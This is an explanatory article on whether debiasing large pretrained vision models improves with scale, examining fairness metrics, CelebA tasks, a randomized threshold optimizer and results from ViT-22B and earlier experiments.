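# Does debiasing large pretrained and fine-tuned models work better or worse as they grow?

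## Debiasing, scale and three ways to ask whether one helps the other

Debiasing means changing a machine learning model, its training or its outputs so that it treats social groups more equally or stops relying on misleading cues. A model that screens loan applicants may reject creditworthy people from one group more often than from another. An image classifier trained on photographs in which most blond people are women may learn that association and misclassify blond men. Remedies for both problems are older than today's large pretrained models, and it isn't obvious whether they should work better or worse on these models.

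*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) reports that its method works particularly well on large networks pretrained on large datasets. By contrast, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that enlarging a network past the point where it fits all its training data made it worse on minority groups, even when training gave those groups extra weight. Both findings can be right because the two teams intervened at different stages, measured bias differently and enlarged different things, though both used the word "overparameterized".

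### What grows when a model is "large"

Scale can mean the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) or the amount of pretraining data. The two often rise together, but an experiment can vary one and hold the other fixed, and there is no reason to assume they have the same effect.

Pretraining trains a model on a broad dataset, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Researchers call the first stage upstream and the second downstream. For example, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, pretrained a network to recognize 1,000 categories of object and then fine-tuned it on facial attributes. In standard fine-tuning, as *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) describes it, the engineer attaches a new final layer with random starting values and then updates every parameter in the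 network. In a linear probe, which is a much lighter procedure, the engineer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, for example a logistic regression on the features from the second-to-last layer, as in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

The choice between them affects what "large" means. A model is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit every training example, exceptions included, and the interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero. A fully trained network with tens of millions of parameters can easily pass that threshold. A linear probe on the same network has one adjustable weight per feature, typically a few thousand in all, so it usually can't fit 160,000 training images perfectly no matter how many frozen parameters sit underneath.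 (With fewer images than features, it usually can.)

When researchers train linear classifiers on the features of larger and larger pretrained networks, as Alabdulmohsin and Lucic did in their scaling experiments, they mostly vary the quality of the features. When they train whole networks of increasing size, as Sagawa and colleagues did for their face task, they also vary the networks' capacity to memorize.

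### Where an intervention acts

Researchers usually sort debiasing interventions by whether they change the data before training, the training itself, or the outputs afterwards. Models that follow written instructions allow a fourth kind, where a user asks for equal treatment in the prompt without changing the data or the parameters.

Interventions on the data include adding synthetic examples, changing labels and discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In *Through a fair looking-glass*, Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2022) used a less common method, training a second network to alter each photograph slightly so that an existing classifier's prediction from the altered image would depend less on the person's apparent sex.

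Interventions during training change the quantity that training minimizes. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on the result. Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, which multiplies the loss of an example from that 1% group by 100. (Some researchers count reweighting as a data intervention, since duplicating examples has much the same effect.) Other methods add a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss, or minimize the loss of whichever group currently does worst.

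Interventions on the outputs leave the trained model unchanged. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose a separate cut-off for each group on any classifier's score, with some randomization where the fairness rule requires it. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, whose method also adjusts outputs, point out that some training-time methods require retraining the network many times, which can take too much computation to be practical for deep networks, and that a customer who rents a model as a service may have access only to its outputs. Both considerations matter more as models grow. However, group-specific cut-offs require each person's group when the decision is made, whereas reweighting needs that information only during training.

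### Four measures of bias on one table

Take a classifier that sorts 200 people into positive and negative. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| True label positive | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, predicted positive | 54 | 21 |
| True label negative | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, predicted positive | 8 | 7 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is the group.

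**Demographic parity**, also known as statistical parity, requires every group to receive the positive prediction at the same rate:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Here the rates are 62% (54 + 8 people) and 28% (21 + 7), a gap of 34 points. Researchers often allow a small gap $\epsilon$ instead of requiring exact equality.

**Equality of opportunity** compares only people whose true label is positive, so it asks for equal true-positive rates:

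$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

The rates are 54/60 = 90% and 21/30 = 70%, a gap of 20 points.

**Equalized odds** adds the same demand for people whose true label is negative:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The false-positive rates are 8/40 = 20% and 7/70 = 10%, so the classifier misses this standard by 20 points on one rate and 10 on the other.

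**Worst-group accuracy** splits people by label and attribute together, which gives four groups here, and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\min_{y,a} \Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, A=a)$$

Accuracy is 90% on group 0's positives, 80% on its negatives, 70% on group 1's positives and 90% on its negatives, so worst-group accuracy is 70%. Splitting by label matters a lot, because overall accuracy is 86% for group 0 and 84% for group 1, and someone who compared only those two figures would see almost no problem. This comparison is common. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), for example, includes it among its criteria as overall accuracy parity.

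Equalized odds and worst-group accuracy are computed from the same four cells, but equalized odds concerns the differences between groups, while worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell. An engineer could satisfy equality of opportunity by lowering group 0's true-positive rate from 90% to group 1's 70%. This would help nobody in group 1, and worst-group accuracy would stay at 70%. A classifier that answers "no" to everyone meets demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds exactly, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A bias figure therefore means very little without an accuracy figure beside it.

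The measures also differ in how they score a perfect classifier. One that got all 200 people right would satisfy equalized odds and score 100% on the worst group, but it would miss demographic parity by 30 points because the base rates differ by that much. Hardt and colleagues made this one of their two main objections to demographic parity. The other was that a lender could meet it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, in equal proportions. The case for demographic parity is strongest when the labels may be prejudiced, because matching them perfectly then has little value.

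### CelebA and its two standard tasks

Many of the main experiments use CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs that Liu and colleagues released. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and each image is labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "eyeglasses", "wavy hair" and "young". Researchers use one of these attributes, "Male", as the record of sex. That label and the dataset's size make CelebA convenient for work on bias. Two other attributes have become standard prediction targets, and they pose quite different problems.

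In Rajabi and colleagues' training split for the "attractive" task, the dataset labels 67.91% of the women as attractive and 27.93% of the men, a 40-point gap in base rates. (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic list a bias of 0.33 for CelebA, so figures from different papers need some care when compared.) A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would also reproduce the gap. Enforcing demographic parity on this task therefore means contradicting some labels, which must lower measured accuracy once the classifier is good enough.

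The "blond hair" task is difficult because blond men are rare in the data. In the version from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show them. Being female is a spurious correlate of being blond, meaning that the link holds in the data but isn't what the task is about. A classifier that called every man dark-haired would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy on those images, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The task doesn't force a trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy, since a classifier that identified everyone's hair color correctly would score 100% on both.

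Critics have objected to both labels and to "Male". Liu and colleagues had "a professional labeling company" assign the attributes, and Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, note that the original paper doesn't explain how the company did it. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the images, and the two disagreed on 377 images for "attractive", 101 for "blond hair" and 23 for "male". They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset, and the original "attractive" labels contradict each other in 482 of them. A classifier that gives the same answer to both copies must get one wrong in each of those 482 pairs, an unavoidable error of almost 5% on the duplicates. For blond hair the figure is about 1%.

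That 1% may matter for a group as small as blond men. Roughly two in five CelebA images carry the "Male" label, so the training set has well over 60,000 images of men. If the company's staff had mistakenly marked one dark-haired man in a hundred as blond, more than 600 of the 1,387 "blond men" would not be blond. This is only an illustration, because blond hair was not among the twelve attributes for which Wu and colleagues estimated error rates. Still, it suggests caution about small differences in worst-group accuracy on this task.

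The "attractive" label records an opinion, which is a deeper problem than noise. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) places it among CelebA's subjective attributes and blond hair among the semi-subjective ones. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found that the label also tracks different traits in each sex. In models trained to predict it, being heavy counted against women but was roughly neutral, or even slightly favourable, for men. Separate cut-offs for the two sexes could equalize how often each receives the label, but they wouldn't change the ranking within each sex, so the double standard would remain. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic say they don't endorse predicting attractiveness and use the task because it exhibits sex-related bias.

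*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) notes that it is unclear whether the "Male" label denotes sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. Park and He treat it as a judgment from appearance. In CelebA studies, "men" and "women" mean people someone at the labelling company judged to be men or women.

### Three readings of "improves with scale"

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team debiases a small model and a large one until each has a demographic parity gap of 5 points on test data.

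| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before debiasing | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy after debiasing | 76% | 84% |
| Parity gap before | 20 points | 12 points |
| Parity gap after | 5 points | 5 points |

Whether debiasing works better on the large model depends on the measure. The large model is more accurate after debiasing (84% against 76% for the small one), but it loses more accuracy to debiasing (6 points against 4), and debiasing removes less of its bias (7 points against 15). A headline such as "debiasing improves with scale" could be based on accuracy after debiasing, while a reader takes it to mean that the large model loses less accuracy.

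Someone who must choose a model to deploy under a fixed limit on bias needs to know its accuracy after debiasing. But that accuracy depends on both how good the model was to begin with and what the intervention did to it, so a large model can score higher simply because it started 10 points ahead.

Accuracy lost isolates the intervention's effect on accuracy, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If a team tunes its ordinary ERM model carelessly, debiasing will appear to reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. Tan and colleagues therefore tune the ERM model first, then check whether the debiased model does at least as well for every group separately. This test is stricter than comparing averages, where a gain for one group can offset a loss for another.

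The amount of bias removed shows whether the intervention worked at all, and it must be measured on test data. A network that fits every training label has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero for every group in the training set, so it satisfies equalized odds there perfectly, however unfair its predictions are on new cases. This measure also favors models that start out more biased, since a model with a 20-point gap has more to remove than one with a 12-point gap.

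None of these comparisons settles whether an untreated model becomes less biased as it grows, which Tan and colleagues pose as a separate question. In the invented example, the large model is 8 points closer to parity before debiasing, and a study that reported only the final gaps would not show this. A larger model could instead start out more biased and still be easier to debias.

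## Adjusting decision thresholds on pretrained vision models

Much of the evidence that debiasing works better at scale comes from a method that Alabdulmohsin and Lucic call the randomized threshold optimizer. It takes a trained classifier and changes only how its scores become yes-or-no decisions. They tested it in 2021 on vision networks of different sizes and with different amounts of pretraining, and in 2023 a larger Google team that included both of them tested it on a model with 22 billion parameters. In both studies, accuracy after debiasing was higher at larger scale. Neither team compared how much accuracy was lost to debiasing at each scale, but the 2021 paper has enough numbers to calculate this for four networks. In that small sample, the pretrained networks lost more accuracy.

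### How the optimizer works

Suppose a classifier gives example $x$ an estimated probability $\hat{p}(x)$ of being truly positive. The optimizer starts from a rescaled version of this estimate:

$$f(x) = 2\hat{p}(x) - 1$$

The score $f(x)$ runs from −1 to +1, and an ordinary classifier answers "yes" whenever it is above zero. The optimizer replaces that rule with $h(x)$, the probability of answering "yes" to a person with a given score and group. The best $h$ is the one that minimizes

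$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\, f(x)]$$

while keeping each group's average $h$ within $\epsilon/2$ of a common target rate $\rho$. Two groups that are both within $\epsilon/2$ of the same target can't differ by more than $\epsilon$, so this condition enforces demographic parity up to a gap of $\epsilon$.

The second part of the objective is lowest when $h$ is 1 for every positive score and 0 for every negative one, as in the original classifier. Parity requires reversing some of these decisions. Each reversal raises this part in proportion to the size of the score, so reversing decisions with scores near zero, where the classifier was least sure, raises it least. The first part, weighted by a small positive number $\gamma$, makes the rule random near the cut-off.

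To solve the problem, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic turn each group's parity condition into two prices: $\lambda_k$ for giving group $k$ too many positive predictions and $\mu_k$ for giving it too few. With the prices fixed, each person becomes a separate small problem, which is to minimize

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}h^2 - \big(f(x) - \lambda_k + \mu_k\big)h$$

Setting the derivative to zero and keeping the result between 0 and 1 gives the final rule:

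$$h_\gamma(x) = \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{f(x) - \lambda_k + \mu_k}{\gamma}\right\}\right\}$$

Each group has its own shift, $\lambda_k - \mu_k$. Below the shift the answer is always "no", and above it the chance of a "yes" rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a ramp of width $\gamma$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and a shift of 0.2, people with an estimated probability below 60% get a "no" and people above 65% get a "yes". Someone at 62.5% gets a "yes" half the time. If the other group's shift is −0.3, its ramp runs from 35% to 40%.

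The optimizer starts all the Lagrange multipliers at zero, then draws examples one at a time and adjusts the multipliers for each example's group up or down. With two groups there are only four multipliers to learn, however large the network is, and the network doesn't need retraining, which makes the method attractive for big models. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic learn the shifts on examples that the classifier did not see in training. They choose $\gamma$ (from five values between 0.01 and 0.2) and $\rho$ (near the overall base rate) on a separate validation set.

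They also prove that parity on these fresh examples carries over to new data, within a margin that depends on the number of examples and groups. The margin is loose. With 50,000 examples, two groups and 95% confidence, it allows an extra gap of about 19 points, whereas the gaps in their CelebA tests were 2 points or less. But the margin doesn't depend on network size, so there is little reason to expect the remaining bias to depend on scale. Accuracy might still depend on it.

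### Why some decisions have to be random

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic show the need for randomness with an example that has only three kinds of people. Scaled up to 60 people, it looks like this:

| | In group 0 | In group 1 | Share truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type −1 | 15 | 15 | 0% |
| Type 0 | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| Type +1 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The obvious choice is to accept everyone of type +1 and reject everyone of type −1. That gives group 0 a positive rate of 10 in 25, or 40%. For parity, the classifier must also accept 14 of the 35 people in group 1, and these should come from type 0. But it can't distinguish between the 20 people of type 0, so the rule with the fewest expected mistakes accepts each of them with probability 14/20, or 7/10. It makes 10 mistakes on average, all on type 0.

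Without randomness, the rule has to treat all 20 the same way. Group 1's positive rate can then only be 0%, 43%, 57% or 100%, while group 0's can only be 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%. The two rates match only if everyone is accepted or everyone is rejected. Rejecting everyone makes fewer mistakes, but it still makes 20, twice as many as the random rule. Even if some gap between the rates is allowed, the best rule in this example stays random until the permitted gap reaches about 17 percentage points.

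Real classifiers run into the same difficulty because neural networks tend to give scores close to −1 or +1, so large numbers of people have nearly the same score. On CelebA's "attractive" task, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic also tested two older adjustments that don't randomize. The reject option classifier, which searches for good fixed cut-offs, left parity gaps of 8 and 15 points on two versions of a network called ResNet50. Shift inference, which multiplies each estimated probability by a correction for the person's group, left gaps of 38 and 35 points. The randomized optimizer left 1 and 2. (The reject option classifier did work on one of the four networks they tried.)

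A drawback of randomness is that two people in the same group with identical scores can receive different answers. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this affects only people whose estimated probability falls within a 5-point band, but that could be many people if scores cluster there.

### What the error bound implies about scale

Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that $x$ is positive, as opposed to the classifier's estimate of it. The accuracy of any rule $h$ is $\mathbb{E}[h(x)(2\eta(x)-1)]$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on $h$. The optimizer can't see $\eta$, so it uses $f(x)$ in place of $2\eta(x) - 1$. If $h^\star$ is the most accurate rule that meets the parity limit, the extra error from using $h_\gamma$ instead splits into two parts:

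$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h^\star - h_\gamma)\,f\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h^\star - h_\gamma)(2\eta - 1 - f)\big]$$

The first part depends on how well the optimizer did its job. The second can't exceed $\mathbb{E}|2\eta - 1 - f|$, because $h^\star$ and $h_\gamma$ both lie between 0 and 1. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's full bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for $N$ fresh examples and $K$ groups, is

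$$\mathrm{err}(h_\gamma) \le \mathrm{err}(h^\star) + 2\gamma + \frac{8(2+1/\gamma)}{N^{1/3}} + \mathbb{E}\big|2\eta(x) - 1 - f(x)\big| + 4\sqrt{\frac{2K + 2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

The task fixes $\mathrm{err}(h^\star)$, and $\gamma$, $N$ and $K$ belong to the debiasing step, so only $\mathbb{E}|2\eta(x) - 1 - f(x)|$ depends on the model. If a larger or better-pretrained network estimates the true probabilities more closely, this term shrinks and so does the bound. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) proved a similar result for tasks with any number of groups and classes. Their method always meets the parity limit, and the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities bounds how far its error can be from the best possible.

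The bound gives no useful numbers at realistic sample sizes. With 50,000 fresh examples and $\gamma = 0.1$, the term containing $N^{1/3}$ is about 2.6, and an error rate can't be higher than 1. Reducing that term to one percentage point would take almost 900 billion examples. So the bound shows one way scale could help, but it can't be used to predict how much.

Debiasing also depends on how well a model's scores reflect uncertainty, so a more accurate model won't necessarily debias better. Suppose 70% of the people who look a certain way are labeled "attractive", so that $2\eta - 1$ is 0.4. A network that gives them all a score of +1 makes the best available decision about each of them, but its score is off by 0.6. This error matters because reversing a decision loses the least accuracy when the label is truly uncertain, and the optimizer can't find those decisions if the network gives everyone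 a score of +1 or −1.

Something like this may have happened in Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's tests on the Adult dataset, which involves predicting from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One of the four classifiers they compared looked up the ten most similar people and used the share of high earners among them as its estimate, which allows only eleven scores. It was the most accurate of the four before debiasing, at 86.8%, and the least accurate afterwards, at 81.3%. The other three lost between 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points.

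The bound compares a debiased model's accuracy with that of the best possible fair rule. It gives no reason to think that a better model will lose less accuracy when it is debiased.

### The 768 experiments

To test the effect of scale, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic ran 768 experiments on what they describe as 16 architectures. Their appendix lists eight designs. Four are Big Transfer (BiT) networks, in two depths and two widths, and each appears three times because it came with three kinds of pretraining. The other four (MobileNetV2, NASNetMobile and two DenseNets) appear once.

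The smallest pretraining dataset was ILSVRC2012, the standard version of ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images. The others were ImageNet-21k, which includes ILSVRC2012 and covers 21,000 categories, and JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of 300 million images in 18,000 categories.

Seven of the twelve yes-or-no tasks used CelebA attributes that the researchers considered not immediately related to sex: smiling, young, attractive, narrow eyes, oval face, pale skin and pointy nose. The other five were to tell whether an image from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes, contained a chair, a car, a handbag, a skateboard or a tennis racket. COCO has no label for sex, so the researchers kept only images whose captions contained either "woman" or "man" but not both.

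For each of sixteen networks and twelve tasks, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features using each of 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the task's data, then applied the optimizer with $\epsilon = 0$. This gave 768 combinations.

Error rates on such different tasks aren't comparable, so Alabdulmohsin and Lucic rescaled them. If $e$ is a network's error after debiasing, and $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest errors that any network achieved on the same task, the rescaled error is

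$$r = \frac{e - e_{\min}}{e_{\max} - e_{\min}}$$

They then averaged $r$ over the twelve tasks. An average of 0 would mean a network was the best on every task, and 1 would mean it was the worst on every task.

This is a reasonable way to rank networks, but it hides how much their errors differ and how accurate they were before debiasing. A task on which all networks have between 20% and 21% error counts as much as one on which they range from 20% to 40%. A large network can also get a rescaled error of 0 and a small one 1 even if the large one lost more accuracy through debiasing. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic conclude that scale improves "the impact of the proposed post-processing rule on test errors", which seems to be a claim about lost accuracy, but their scaling figures contain only errors after debiasing.

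With that reading, the results favor larger models. Among the eight networks pretrained on ILSVRC2012, those with more parameters had lower rescaled errors. But the four large networks are all BiT models and the four small ones come from other design families, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from differences in design or training.

The evidence on pretraining data is better controlled. For all four BiT networks, the version pretrained on JFT-300M had the best average rank after debiasing. JFT-300M differs from ImageNet in content as well as size, so the researchers also pretrained a ResNet50 on different-sized subsets of ImageNet-21k. Larger subsets again gave lower errors after debiasing. The network and image source stayed the same in that experiment, so the amount of data is the most likely cause.

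### Accuracy lost on CelebA

The numbers for accuracy lost come from another part of the paper, where Alabdulmohsin and Lucic compare their optimizer with other methods on the "attractive" task. They trained ResNet50 and the smaller MobileNet once from scratch and once from ImageNet-pretrained weights. The accuracy-lost column below was calculated by subtraction.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy lost | Parity gap before | Parity gap after |
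|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, from scratch | 77.8% | 71.3% | 6.5 points | 43 points | 1 point |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 79.7% | 71.7% | 8.0 points | 40 points | 2 points |
| MobileNet, from scratch | 76.9% | 71.8% | 5.1 points | 35 points | 1 point |
| MobileNet, pretrained | 79.3% | 72.8% | 6.5 points | 38 points | 0.2 points |

After debiasing, both pretrained networks are still more accurate than the same networks trained from scratch, but they lose more accuracy in the process. Pretraining gave ResNet50 a lead of 1.9 points before debiasing and only 0.4 points after it. For MobileNet, the lead shrank from 2.4 points to 1.0. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic also ran the older threshold method of Hardt and colleagues on the same networks. It reduced accuracy much more overall, and the pretrained networks again lost more. ResNet50 lost 11.9 points when trained from scratch and 12.2 when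 pretrained, while MobileNet lost 10.5 and 11.8. This is probably partly because a classifier that reproduces unequal labels more faithfully loses more accuracy when parity prevents it from reproducing them.

The table gives even less reason to think that having more parameters helps debiasing. ResNet50 is several times larger than MobileNet. With or without pretraining, it was slightly more accurate than MobileNet before debiasing and slightly less accurate afterward. The rescaled errors suggest the opposite, though they come from linear classifiers on frozen features from a different set of networks.

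This evidence is not strong, because it comes from only four networks, two designs and one task. The CelebA accuracies also have no error ranges, so a difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The extra loss from pretraining is a little more convincing because it was about 1.5 points for both designs. Establishing whether the pattern is general would require the before-and-after accuracies from all 768 experiments.

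Debiasing doesn't always reduce accuracy. In another test, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic predicted which of 30,000 credit card clients would default. They biased the training data by discarding about half of the records that didn't fit a chosen pairing of sex and outcome, and left the test data unchanged. Debiasing made all four classifiers more accurate, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The classifiers had learned a link between sex and default that the researchers had largely created, and the optimizer removed some of its effect.

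CelebA's test labels share the bias, so predictions that correct for it count as errors. Whether a study finds that debiasing lowers accuracy can therefore depend on its test labels, regardless of scale.

### A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters

The 2023 test used much larger models, all of them vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and process them with the same kind of architecture that large language models use. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B on about 4 billion images and compared it with four smaller models, ViT-L, ViT-g, ViT-G and ViT-e. ViT-G has 1.8 billion parameters, ViT-e has 3.9 billion and ViT-22B has 21.7 billion.

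For the fairness test, the team trained a logistic regression on each model's frozen features to predict "attractive" or "smiling" in CelebA. They then applied the randomized threshold optimizer with limits of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points on the parity gap between men and women. At every limit, accuracy after debiasing rose with scale. This extends the 2021 result to far larger models and shows that it also holds when some gap is allowed.

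Scale alone did not improve demographic parity. Before debiasing, models of every size had gaps between the sexes close to those in the labels, which are 40 points for "attractive" and 14 points for "smiling". Djolonga and colleagues find this unsurprising in models that predict the labels accurately. Padlewski and Djolonga (2023) write in Google's announcement of the model, *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters*, that scaling up "helps in mitigating such issues", and they name demographic parity as the measure of one of them. This is true only in the sense that larger models are more accurate after debiasing.

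The team also looked at accuracy for each sex before debiasing. It tended to rise with scale for both men and women, and the gap between them was smaller for ViT-22B than for the smaller models. But the gap was never large. The chart's axis goes up to 1.2 percentage points for "attractive" and 1.7 for "smiling". An improvement of at most a point or so is too small to support a strong conclusion. The team also didn't report true-positive rates for each sex. And because these figures describe models before debiasing, they are evidence about how bias changes with scale, not how well debiasing works.

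An appendix repeats the test with two other measures. Expected calibration error is the average difference between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Oracle collaborative AUC measures how well a model performs when it can refer a small share of its least certain cases (0.5% here) to a human expert. Both improved with scale at each parity limit, and Padlewski and Djolonga present the calibration result as important additional support.

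The calibration charts may add very little to the accuracy charts. Calibration error within each sex was below about 0.02 before debiasing. After debiasing, it was roughly 0.20 to 0.26 for "attractive" and 0.07 to 0.11 for "smiling", almost the same as the error rates, which were roughly 21% to 27% and 7% to 11%. This is probably because the optimizer turns most scores into 0 or 1, and when every score is 0 or 1, calibration error equals the error rate. The calibration charts do show that the output no longer works as an estimate of probability after debiasing, a drawback that neither publication discusses.

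Differences in pretraining data may also complicate the comparison across model sizes. In the same paper's depth-estimation experiments, Djolonga and colleagues note that ViT-L was pretrained on less data than ViT-e, while ViT-e and ViT-22B were pretrained on the same data. If the fairness test used the same versions, only the comparison between ViT-e and ViT-22B isolates the effect of parameter count.

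### What a linear probe leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence on scale comes from linear classifiers on frozen features. That is sensible for a model with 22 billion parameters, because fine-tuning it can take about as many resources as training it. But the resulting classifier can be very different from a fine-tuned one. On VTAB-1k, a collection of 19 varied image tasks, Djolonga and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 63.2% for a linear probe on ViT-22B and 76.7% for full fine-tuning. On the "structured" tasks, such as counting objects or judging their orientation, the averages were 35.7% and 61.8%. There was no real difference on specialized images, such as medical and satellite pictures.

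It is unknown whether the "attractive" task is more like the structured tasks or the specialized ones, and the answer would affect the result. If fine-tuning makes a model more accurate, debiasing might also reduce its accuracy more, as it did for the pretrained networks in 2021. Fine-tuning also changes the features, which could increase or decrease their reliance on cues related to sex. If a fine-tuned network memorizes its training images, its scores tend to move toward −1 and +1, where they give the optimizer the least information.

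Probes on larger models also have more weights. A linear probe on ViT-22B uses 6,144 features, compared with 1,792 for ViT-e and 1,024 for ViT-L, so the logistic regression has six times as many weights on ViT-22B as on ViT-L. In the depth experiments, the team checked whether this kind of difference explained ViT-22B's advantage and found that it had little effect. They don't report such a check for the fairness results.

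The test is also narrow. It covers two attributes, one dataset of celebrity photographs, one sensitive attribute and one definition of bias. The accuracy lost could change with scale quite differently under equalized odds, which doesn't force an accurate classifier to contradict its labels.

### Later evidence

No later study appears to have rerun the randomized threshold optimizer on models of increasing size. The 2023 test is the closest to a replication, but it isn't independent because both inventors of the method were on the team. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat either study in full because the JFT dataset is private.

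*Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions* (2022), by other researchers, used the optimizer as a baseline and found that it reduced the parity gap more than the paper's own method did. This supports the claim that the optimizer removes bias, but the comparison did not test the effect of scale.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the largest test of threshold adjustment in general. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on tabular data, mostly from the US census, using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. On each dataset, they picked the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and gave it group-specific thresholds for equalized odds. At every level of permitted bias, this model matched or beat all the others.

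If Cruz and Hardt's result carries over to images, scale should help debiasing, because an engineer could take the most accurate model available and adjust its thresholds. But the result doesn't fit the small CelebA table, where the pretrained ResNet50 was the most accurate network before debiasing and the pretrained MobileNet was the most accurate afterwards. Cruz and Hardt suggest that thresholds did so well in their tests because the best tabular models produce scores close to the true probabilities. They didn't test images, and adjusting thresholds may work less well there because of the clumped scores that Alabdulmohsin and Lucic saw in neural networks.

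*OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit that also adjusts thresholds, provides some support from image data. On CelebA attributes, its test results were fairer and more accurate than those of the other fairness methods compared, including adversarial training. However, the comparison didn't vary the size of the network.

More recent work has turned to other interventions. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains a single model and lets the user set the balance between accuracy and fairness afterwards. It includes tests with larger architectures, but it changes the training, so it can't confirm a result about thresholds. *FairSplit* (2026) separates out a part of a model's features that carries less information about the sensitive attribute. On CelebA with three frozen pretrained networks, it improved every fairness measure while keeping at least 95% of the original average precision. On FairFace, another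 set of face photographs, it cut the parity gap of a fully fine-tuned vision transformer from 23.0 to 9.5 points and kept 97% of the average precision. These results show that large pretrained models can be debiased with or without fine-tuning, but the three frozen networks don't test the effect of scale because they differ in design and pretraining as well as size.

Tan and colleagues varied model size across seven datasets and measured both accuracy and fairness. Larger models were slightly more accurate overall, but accuracy for the worst-off group didn't improve consistently, and the fairness measures followed no clear pattern. This agrees with the finding that scale alone left demographic parity unchanged in the vision transformers. It gives less support to the finding that scale narrows the accuracy gap between the sexes, which may be specific to very large pretrained models or to CelebA.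 Tan and colleagues recommend that anyone with a limited budget use a moderate model size and focus on tuning the training settings.

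## Why a more accurate model can lose more accuracy to a fairness rule

In the CelebA tests, the pretrained networks lost more accuracy when made to satisfy demographic parity than the same networks trained from scratch, but they were still slightly more accurate afterwards. Both results make sense in theory. To meet a fairness rule, an engineer has to reverse some of a model's decisions, and reversing a decision loses more accuracy when that decision was more likely to be right. But a model with better information can always be made to act like one with worse information, so it shouldn't end up less accurate under the same rule.

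### What a reversal costs

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision with confidence $p$, which is at least 50%. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, so that decisions with confidence 80% are right 80% of the time. If the engineer keeps the decision, it is right with probability $p$. If the engineer reverses it, it is right with probability $1-p$. The expected loss is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

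If a model makes 100 decisions with 60% confidence, reversing them all reduces the number of correct answers from 60 to 40, a loss of 20. If a more confident model makes them with 95% confidence, the number falls from 95 to 5, a loss of 90, which is 4.5 times as large.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved a version of this for whole classifiers. They define the cost of fairness as the extra error of the best fair classifier compared with the best unrestricted one. With a cut-off of 50%, this cost is the average of $|\eta(x) - 1/2|$, counting only the people whose decisions change, where $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that person $x$ is positive. That is half of $2p-1$, because their error measure counts each mistake as half. (The formula needs another term if the best fair rule is partly random.)

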